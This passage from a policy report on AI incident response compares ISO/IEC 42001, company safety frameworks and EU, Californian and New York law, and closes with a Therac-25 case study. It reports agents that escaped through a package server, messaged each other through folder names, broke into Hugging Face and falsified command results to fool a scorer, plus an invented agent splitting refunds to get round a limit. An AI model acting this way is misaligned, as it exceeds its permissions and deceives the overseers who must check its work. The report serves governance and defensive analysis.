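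| 2. Escalate | Define responsibilities | Define roles (5.3); a way to report concerns (Annex A) | Assign responsibility for shutdown (2.4) | Escalate as needed | Set severity scores in advance |
| 3. Contain | No specific step | 10.2(a) | Deactivate the system (2.4) | Contain and remove the threat | Stop the agent automatically; pause similar ones |
| 4. Find the cause | General analysis | 10.2(b) | No explicit step | Establish the root cause | Preserve evidence; have people verify key facts |
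| 5. Change a safeguard | Revise controls | 10.2(c) and (e) | Improve with updates (4.2) | Improvement category | Patch, rebuild and strengthen controls |
| 6. Check that it works | Assess whether the treatment worked | 10.2(d); 8.3 | Assess controls regularly (MEASURE 1.2) | Verify restored systems; run tests and exercises | Test controls and replay the incident before restart |
| 7. Look elsewhere | No specific step | 10.2(b)(3) | No explicit step | Look for other affected systems | Investigate similar agents |

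The general standards are least helpful on escalation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define roles and decide what it will communicate, when and to whom, but leaves all of those decisions to the organisation. Neither ISO standard sets a time limit for passing on a warning. OpenAI's responders on 27 June could have followed a compliant system and still kept their finding within the team, if the company's own rules did not tell them to send it further.

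Under one control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation decides at which phases to keep event logs, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use". That wording does not clearly cover training or evaluation, where most of the serious agent incidents of 2026 occurred. An organisation can also leave out an Annex A control if it documents a justification.

The October practices address those incidents much more closely. They recommend that, before restarting, a company rebuild from verified copies and confirm that its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The company would also record its decision to restart and the risk it accepted. OpenAI has not described doing anything like this for its restart of 7 July. The practices also recommend replaying the incident, but only as one of several tests.

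Two further practices are specific to AI. Investigators should cross-check their findings with models from outside the family that caused the incident. METR's team could not fully do this when GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts of attacks it had taken part in. After an incident in training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. OpenAI's decision to discard the September training run served the same purpose.

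### An invented refund case under clause 10.2

Suppose an online retailer lets a customer-service agent pay refunds of up to $100 but requires an employee's approval for larger ones. A customer asks for $240, and the agent, which is supposed to resolve complaints quickly, pays three refunds of $80. Over 12 days it does the same on 31 orders, for a total of $6,900. No customer complains. A clerk in the accounts department finds the payments because several have the same order number.

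| Part of clause 10.2 | What the retailer does | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Control the problem and deal with its consequences | Removes the agent's access to payments, then decides for each order whether the customer was owed the money | Who noticed, who stopped the agent and when; the orders, amounts and outcomes |
| (b)(1) and (2) Review it and find the causes | Reads the logs and finds that the payment tool checks each payment, not the total for an order | The logs, a timeline, the cause and the explanations that investigators rejected |
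| (b)(3) Look for similar problems | Searches two other agents that use the tool and finds six split vouchers | Which systems and dates staff searched, how, and what they found, even if nothing |
| (c) Take the action needed | Makes the tool enforce the limit on the order's total | The change, who approved it and when it took effect for each agent |
| (d) Review its effectiveness | Replays the 31 conversations, has testers try other ways round the limit, then watches orders with several payments for three months | The pass mark, set beforehand; the results; the decision to restore access |
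| (e) Change the management system | Requires a test of cumulative limits before any agent gets a payment tool | The revised procedure and its date |

The clause requires less documentation than the last column lists. It explicitly requires evidence of the nature of the nonconformity, the actions taken and the results of any corrective action. It does not separately require records of rejected explanations or of the reasoning behind the diagnosis. But without those records, someone reviewing the case a year later cannot tell whether the retailer looked for a cause or accepted the first one that came to mind.

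The first explanation here would probably be that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The obvious fix would be a firmer instruction, which might work for a while. A limit enforced by the payment tool is better because it holds even when the agent misreads its instructions or finds a reason to ignore them.

The effectiveness check has to last long enough to distinguish a working fix from chance. The agent split refunds on about 2.6 orders a day, so if the fix had done nothing, there would still be an 8% chance of a day without any split refunds (assuming that cases arrive at random). A week without any would show that the fix had an effect, but not that the agent had no other way around the limit. If the agent used another method once a month on average, a one-month check would have a 37% chance of missing it, and a three-month check a 5% chance.

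Clause 10.2 could lead the retailer to do too little, because it requires corrective actions to be "appropriate to the effects of the nonconformities encountered". The effect was $6,900, some of which the customers were owed anyway, so a cheap fix looks appropriate. But the agent had got past a limit by dividing a forbidden action into permitted ones, as an OpenAI model did when it split a login token. If the retailer later lets the agent pay suppliers, the same behaviour could cost far more. The problem is greatest with a near miss, which may have no effects at all. The clause allows a company to do more than the damage justifies, but something other than the clause has to prompt it.

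Whether a refund counts as a control incident also depends on who initiated it. NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, so the refund case could qualify if the retailer considers the actions significant. If a customer had used hidden text in a message to trick the agent into paying, the three agencies would treat the action as instructed, and it would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Under ISO/IEC 42001, both versions are nonconformities because both break the refund limit. A retailer that counted only control incidents would miss the second version, even though the same change to the payment tool would stop both.

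### What sets off a review at the AI companies

The safety frameworks start instead from how dangerous a model's abilities are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the ideal form as a pair of thresholds. If a measure of risk reaches one threshold, the company's safeguards must reach the matching one, and if they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment. The thresholds are meant to apply before anything goes wrong, so the scheme has no obvious place for incidents.

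The versions that the four largest developers published in 2025 mostly follow this pattern.

| Company | Main event that triggers a review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model may reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic | A model is much more capable than the last one tested, or enough time has passed | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer"; the board approves changes to the policy |
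| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold, set before a critical level of ability | Internal governance councils |
| Meta | A model may make one of a list of catastrophic outcomes possible | Senior managers |

An incident could still reopen a decision under some of these texts. OpenAI's framework called for a review if there was reasonable evidence that safeguards were not working, and for a faster process when a severe risk developed suddenly. Anthropic's required plans for incidents such as the theft of a model. But none of the four specified how many days a company had to change a safeguard after an incident, and a scheduled review of the whole framework is too slow for a weakness that agents can exploit within two days.

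Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI is rewriting its own. OpenAI announced this on 18 August 2026, 29 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, which shows that a company can reopen its framework soon after an incident. It is less clear whether the incident forced the rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to OpenAI's concern about Astra's hacking ability. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach. Both causes were present in the same month, so outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

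It is also uncertain who at OpenAI would carry out such a review. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the intrusion. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation need not weaken the work, but the people who assess severe risks need to receive incident reports, and those reports can fail to reach them when teams change.

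Companies made many of the summer's safeguard changes outside their frameworks. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts, for example, appeared in its August update, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* summarises. Anthropic announced its rules for outside testers in a post. This is quicker than amending a framework, and speed was important. But later readers have to piece together a company's promises from several documents, and a promise in a post may be easier to drop without notice.

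### The assessment against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling".

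| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. AI companies have the least reason to wait for new research here, because other industries worked out these roles long ago. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received no such credit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

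Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. This is a serious gap for a feedback loop, because no company had listed the risk of agents sending one another messages through folder names. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like a pause, and did not make clear who had the final say. After an incident, an outsider could not use such wording to show that a company had broken its promise. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions of their frameworks without explaining why.

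The scores measure what companies have published, and a company may do more or less than that. SaferAI checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and its scoring involved judgement. It also measured companies against a scheme that one of the paper's authors had helped to propose. The ranking may therefore be less reliable than the finding about the peer ceiling, which counts only practices that at least one AI company had already committed to. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, so they cannot show whether the summer's incidents led to better commitments.

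### Procedure and results

Management standards are often criticised for certifying procedure without measuring results. This criticism partly applies to ISO/IEC 42001, whose introduction states that it avoids specific guidance on management processes. Its internal audits check whether an organisation meets the standard and the requirements the organisation set for itself, so the retailer could have passed the same audit with a $10,000 refund limit and an agent that gave away far more money.

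Taken literally, though, the objection is wrong, because Clause 10.2 requires a review of whether corrective action was effective, and the standard defines effectiveness partly by whether "planned results are achieved". Results therefore count, but the organisation sets its own targets. A company that aims to stop a dangerous run within a day meets its target if it takes six hours, while one that aims for 30 minutes misses its target if it takes an hour. Only the second has a nonconformity to correct, although it stopped the run much sooner, and a customer cannot tell from the certificate which company is which.

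The usual argument against fixed requirements is that AI changes too fast for them. A standard that prescribed particular filters in 2023 would probably not have covered agents that get online through a package server. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for organisations of every size and lets each match its controls to the risks of its own systems. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a shop's chatbot should have different controls. Standards bodies also work slowly. The edition of ISO 31000 now under revision is from 2018, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices within three months of the first public report that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

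This is a good argument for leaving the choice of safeguards open, but a weaker one for leaving the measurements open, because some measurements do not depend on the technology. The time from breach to detection, the time from alert to stop, and the share of corrected weaknesses that recur would mean much the same for a chatbot as for a swarm of agents. OpenAI published the times for its responses of 19 July and 20 September, so anyone can already compare the two.

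Companies can also game fixed measures. A company judged on its number of incidents can improve its figures by detecting fewer, and one judged on its time to closure can close cases early. Measuring detection delay as well would expose some of this, if outsiders can report incidents and an independent auditor can inspect the logs. The October practices recommend outside auditors, but a company can decline to use them. The law determines whether it must report an incident.

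## What the law requires after an AI incident

After an AI incident, a law can require a company to report it, investigate the cause, change a safeguard and prove that the change worked. Current laws focus on reporting. The European Union (EU) also requires investigation and corrective action, whereas California and New York largely leave both to the company. None of the laws in the table expressly requires a company to test the changed safeguard and show a regulator the result.

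| Law | Trigger | Report | Investigate | Change a safeguard | Prove that it worked | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 9, 20, 72 and 73) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement) | Yes, without delay | Yes: correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Only general duties to test and monitor | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for the main duties |
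| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office, within 2 to 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Yes, to the root cause | Report corrective measures; review the safety framework and model report | No specific test | 2 August 2025 (Article 55) |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No | Only what the company's own framework promises | No | 1 January 2026 |
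| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | As in California | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how the system performs in use, and the provider must continuously use those data to update its risk assessment, even if no incident has occurred.

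Under Article 20 of the AI Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 20 AI Act*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* allows an incomplete first report, so the provider must meet the deadline even if it is unsure of the cause. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* includes product recalls among them.

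Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission worries that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily overwritten. OpenAI's July repair illustrates the danger, since rebuilding the package server also wiped the agents' message board. Read literally, though, the rule covers changes made during an investigation, so a hurried repair that destroys evidence might fall outside it.

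The EU has delayed most of these duties through an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The duty of corrective action now starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, according to the institute's *Article 20*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems apply.

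### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* gives the deadline as "without undue delay", with no number of days.

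The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns that phrase into deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. Commitment 9 gives a signatory two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

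The reports must include the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report them.

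Two other measures in the Code concern the safeguards themselves. Measure 1.3 requires a company to reassess its safety framework when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. Measure 7.6 requires it to update its model report, the document in which it argues that a model's risks are acceptable, when something materially undermines that argument. Both measures list serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, as examples of triggers. A breach at one company could therefore oblige a competitor to review its own safeguards, which would be an extent check across the industry.

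Both measures are weak because the company itself judges whether the grounds exist. After a reassessment it must update the framework "as appropriate", so the Code does not guarantee any particular change. METR (2025) published a template framework, based partly on the Code, with a separate section for the events that trigger a reassessment. A company that fills in that section before an incident has less room to decide afterwards that the incident was not important enough to trigger one.

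Few plans had been published when these duties began. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, which included escalation thresholds and on-call staff and incorporated past lessons. Yet the on-call responders' finding of 27 June 2026 did not reach the leaders who designed the July repair. An exercise that tested the plan might have exposed this problem, but a duty to have a plan would not have.

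### State laws and a possible federal one

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing power to train. Under its reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, a report must include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company does not have to name a cause or a corrective action. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but is not required to. The state could receive a report 15 days after the company discovers an incident and never learn whether anyone fixed the problem.

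Other developers would learn even less. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the versions sent to the legislature and the governor may omit trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised summary each year. The summaries may help lawmakers see trends, but in July Irregular's clients needed a warning within days.

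SB 53 covers the later steps of the loop indirectly. Large developers must publish safety frameworks that describe how they respond to incidents, and must review them every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must also follow these frameworks, and O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. If OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for severe alerts into its framework, California could penalise it for ignoring the rule. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to keep the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in their frameworks.

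Checking compliance is harder still. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

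*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California had narrowed its duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill, the RAISE Act, covered potential harm. Later amendments brought the New York text closer to California's but kept a shorter deadline. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. An outside auditor could check whether a corrective action works if the audit covers past incidents as well as current policies.

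The proposed federal FRONTIER Act had not become law by 9 September 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local on that date, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with any future federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. Congress could also override state laws, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned about when reviewing another proposed federal framework. If Congress does so before a federal regime can function, companies will for a time have no working rules to follow.

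### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

California's answer was no. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
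- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count inside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

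The first three do not fit, because nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing suggests damage approaching $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of about 700 agents that attacked another company, but SB 53 counts a loss of control, the third type, only if it injures someone.

The intrusion comes closer to fitting the fourth kind of incident. The statutory exception for evaluations is narrower than Mission Local's description, which would exclude any incident that occurred during one. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the test's purpose did not cover the deception by some agents, which falsified command results in the record of their work. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its monitoring, and that small trials of a technique did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Snow's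 reading is therefore reasonable, but not the only one possible.

The EU's Code is a better fit because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. Its account of the chain of events would have had to include the earlier escapes through the package server. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July and its technical report on 26 August, so the Code might not have produced information much sooner. But it would have given the AI Office a formal account and a basis for asking questions that METR's agreed terms excluded, such as how well OpenAI had handled its own repairs.

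The Code might not apply, for two reasons. First, the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, and a breach that Hugging Face stopped within days might not have done enough harm to qualify. Second, the Act excludes models used only for research and development before release. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but most of the agents ran on the research model. A company could cite this distinction to report only the small part of an incident that involved its released model, even though the agents running on both models shared a message board.

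The deadline for the final report depends on what "resolved" means. If OpenAI had counted the incident as resolved on 20 July, when it stopped the agents, the report would have been due on 18 September. Another agent escaped through the gap in DNS filtering two days after that deadline. Defining an incident as resolved only after an effectiveness check would add the missing fourth duty without a new law.

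Neither the Code nor SB 53 would clearly have required a report of the late-May sighting or the 27 June alert. No outside company had yet suffered a known breach through the package server, and the agents had injured nobody. Under the Code, those events could have prompted a review of the framework as near misses, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised that they were near misses.

### The changes that OpenAI and Wiener wanted

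On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says it was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the definition as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models getting around a company's internal controls.

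This definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably the agent that opened private files on the Australian Medicare portal. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover failed attacks. But it leaves out the message board and the takeover of the package server, because both happened inside OpenAI's own systems. The second proposal would require better protection against such events, but would not require a company to tell anyone when that protection fails. The request would therefore cover the damaging event but not most of its precursors.

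Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one expert's view that costly rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. The article says OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls the request for regulation a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that year did not name the bill. Whatever the motive, a duty to monitor models in training would have addressed a real failure, since none of OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning covered the ExploitGym runs.

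State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener's claim is plausible, because SB 1047 counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and critical failures of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury. The dispute would then have been about whether the intrusion increased that risk, which is a more useful question for a regulator than whether anyone got hurt.

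In early September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a shared framework for pacing development, with verification by third parties. KTVU quotes them as saying that the framework should not replace government action. A pacing agreement could give companies time to finish corrective actions, but it would not settle which incidents they have to report.

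### How wide should the duty be?

The argument for a wider reporting duty is that it is easiest to intervene at the precursor stage. The first argument against it is that handling more reports would take up the regulator's time. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Experts advising Newsom had already raised the problem in 2025. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarises their concern that governments may struggle to define an adverse event and to find the staff to monitor the reports.

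A wider reporting duty is worth having only if the agency can sort the reports it receives. Suppose a narrow rule produces 10 reports a year, 8 of them important, and a wide rule produces 1,000, 40 of them important. If the agency can study only 200 reports and picks them at random, it will study about 8 important ones under the wide rule, no more than under the narrow one. If it can sort the reports so that those 200 include three quarters of the important ones, it will study 30. California's four-item reports contain little information the agency could use to sort them.

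*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats this sorting as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. It presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic. Such moves bring expertise to government and industry but leave fewer specialists who are independent of both.

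The more serious danger is that companies will search less thoroughly for incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that discovers none has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare access, and Anthropic found its January breach, only by going back through old records. Under a broad reporting duty with heavy penalties, each such search could expose the company to new legal trouble, and a cautious lawyer might advise against starting one. Penalties for late reporting can't correct this, because a company that avoids searching doesn't miss the deadline.

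A duty to monitor works better, because it makes failing to look a violation. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's first amendment, even with its narrow definition. The duty would work best alongside some protection for companies that report promptly. The Commission says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Companies would have more reason to trust the Commission's assurance if the law also barred regulators from using a prompt report as the sole basis for a fine. Penalties for concealment and for ignoring known weaknesses could stay in place.

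Someone also has to act on the reports. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and report to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. But these rules cover what a model writes, not agents that escape. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a US government agency help amend a company's safety procedures after an incident. A company could then no longer close a case alone. The agency would need enough expertise to challenge the company's diagnosis. It would also share responsibility for the repair, which could make it reluctant to admit later that the repair had failed, so a separate auditor could check whether the repair worked.

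## Therac-25: a repair aimed at the wrong cause

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repaired it in 1985 after the second overdose, but nobody established that the repair worked, and four more overdoses followed. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the story together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

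The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, or deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable rotated either the target and filter into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. A third position held a mirror for lining up the patient, during which the beam was supposed to be off. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient could receive a huge dose in under a second.

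On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from an older Therac program. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

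### Six overdoses

| Overdose | What the hospital reported | What AECL concluded | What other users heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | Its physicist asked whether the machine could fail to spread an electron beam | This could not happen | Nothing |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | A suspected overdose | A switch that sensed the turntable's position had probably failed | Check the turntable by eye; later, that a repair had made the machine safer |
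| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | A striped burn | Neither the machine nor the operator could have caused it | No known warning |
| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | A patient who felt a shock, and the error message "Malfunction 54" | An overdose was impossible; perhaps there was an electrical fault | No known warning |
| Tyler, 11 April 1986 | A second burn after the same message, then a way to reproduce the fault | A software fault | Disable the key that moves the cursor up |
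| Yakima, 17 January 1987 | A burn across the treatment area | A different software fault | Check the turntable by eye; nine days later, detailed instructions |

A typical treatment dose was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Estimates for five of the six overdoses range from 8,000 to 25,000 rads. Both Tyler patients died of their injuries. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose injuries. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of an arm.

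The hospitals had little chance of connecting these events. In February 1986, seven months after the Hamilton overdose, AECL wrote to Yakima that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The Marietta patient had also sued AECL by then. Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, said that AECL staff gave him the same assurance a month later. The Tyler hospital tested the machine, found no electrical fault and put it back into service on 7 April, four days before the next overdose.

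US rules required manufacturers and importers to report serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but hospitals had no such duty until Congress changed the law in 1990. Government auditors found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

The machine also gave its operators poor information. The beam was too intense for the dose sensors, which gave readings that were far too low. In Hamilton the display showed "no dose", and the operator pressed the key to proceed four more times. At Tyler it showed 6 units out of 202, and the operator pressed the key once more while the patient was trying to get off the table. That day the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Such stoppages were common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The manuals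 did not usefully explain "Malfunction 54", and Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had intended such messages only for its own development work.

### The repair after Hamilton

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL sent an engineer, warned users and announced a recall. Its staff could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected that one of three small switches had briefly given the wrong signal about the turntable's position. They simulated such an error and found that a single bad signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position, and that a locking pin could engage when the turntable was well out of place. AECL changed the design so that the computer could identify the position even if one switch failed.

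In September 1985 AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the FDA that it could "only suspect" the cause of the accident. Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive.

Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have multiplied the small probability of a switch failure by the probabilities that other interlocks would fail too. That calculation might describe the risk from the switches, but it leaves out every other way to cause an overdose. If switch failures had accounted for 90% of the risk and the repair had eliminated them, the other 10% would have remained, and the machine would have been only ten times safer. For the whole machine to become 100,000 times safer, the switches must have accounted for at least 99.999% of the risk, and AECL did not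 even know whether they had caused the one accident it was investigating.

AECL's claim that its repair had improved safety by five orders of magnitude then made the next overdose harder to recognise. Staff at Yakima, looking for the cause of a patient's striped burn, even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had just installed new safety devices, and he cited the claimed improvement. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that people often keep trusting such calculations after accidents have shown them to be wrong.

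A switch may have failed in Hamilton. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those in a Yakima overdose that AECL later traced to software. Ed Miller, an FDA official, reached the same view in 1987. Nobody can settle the question now. A record of the machine's internal state might have settled it, but the Therac-25 kept none.

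### Why a quiet period proved little

After the repair, AECL knew of no new overdose for several months, partly because nobody recognised the one in December. Even if there had been no accidents, that would have been weak evidence that the repair had worked. Hospitals had used Therac-25s since 1983, at first apparently without incident, even though the machines already contained the software faults that later injured patients.

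The known overdoses came about once every three months on average. At that rate, even a useless repair had about a 40% chance of being followed by three months without an overdose. Confirming AECL's figure of a 100,000-fold reduction with 95% confidence would have required the eleven machines in use to run for about 80,000 years without an overdose.

A long enough period without accidents can be informative. Leveson reports that the US Navy lost a submarine every three years on average until 1963, when it created a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and that it lost none of the submarines in the programme over the next 54 years. At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so this is strong evidence of an improvement, although it cannot show which change was responsible. SUBSAFE does not accept predicted probabilities as evidence of safety, only facts that someone can verify by observation,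 measurement or testing.

Other signs suggested that the Hamilton problem was still unresolved. In September 1985 a consultant to the clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, independent of the computer. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock and for a full shutdown after any dose-rate fault. In January 1986 the clinic's lawyer wrote about continuing trouble with the turntable, including four incidents at Hamilton. AECL installed no independent interlock at that time. Instead of requiring a full shutdown, it reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment after a fault from five to three.

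### Two different software faults

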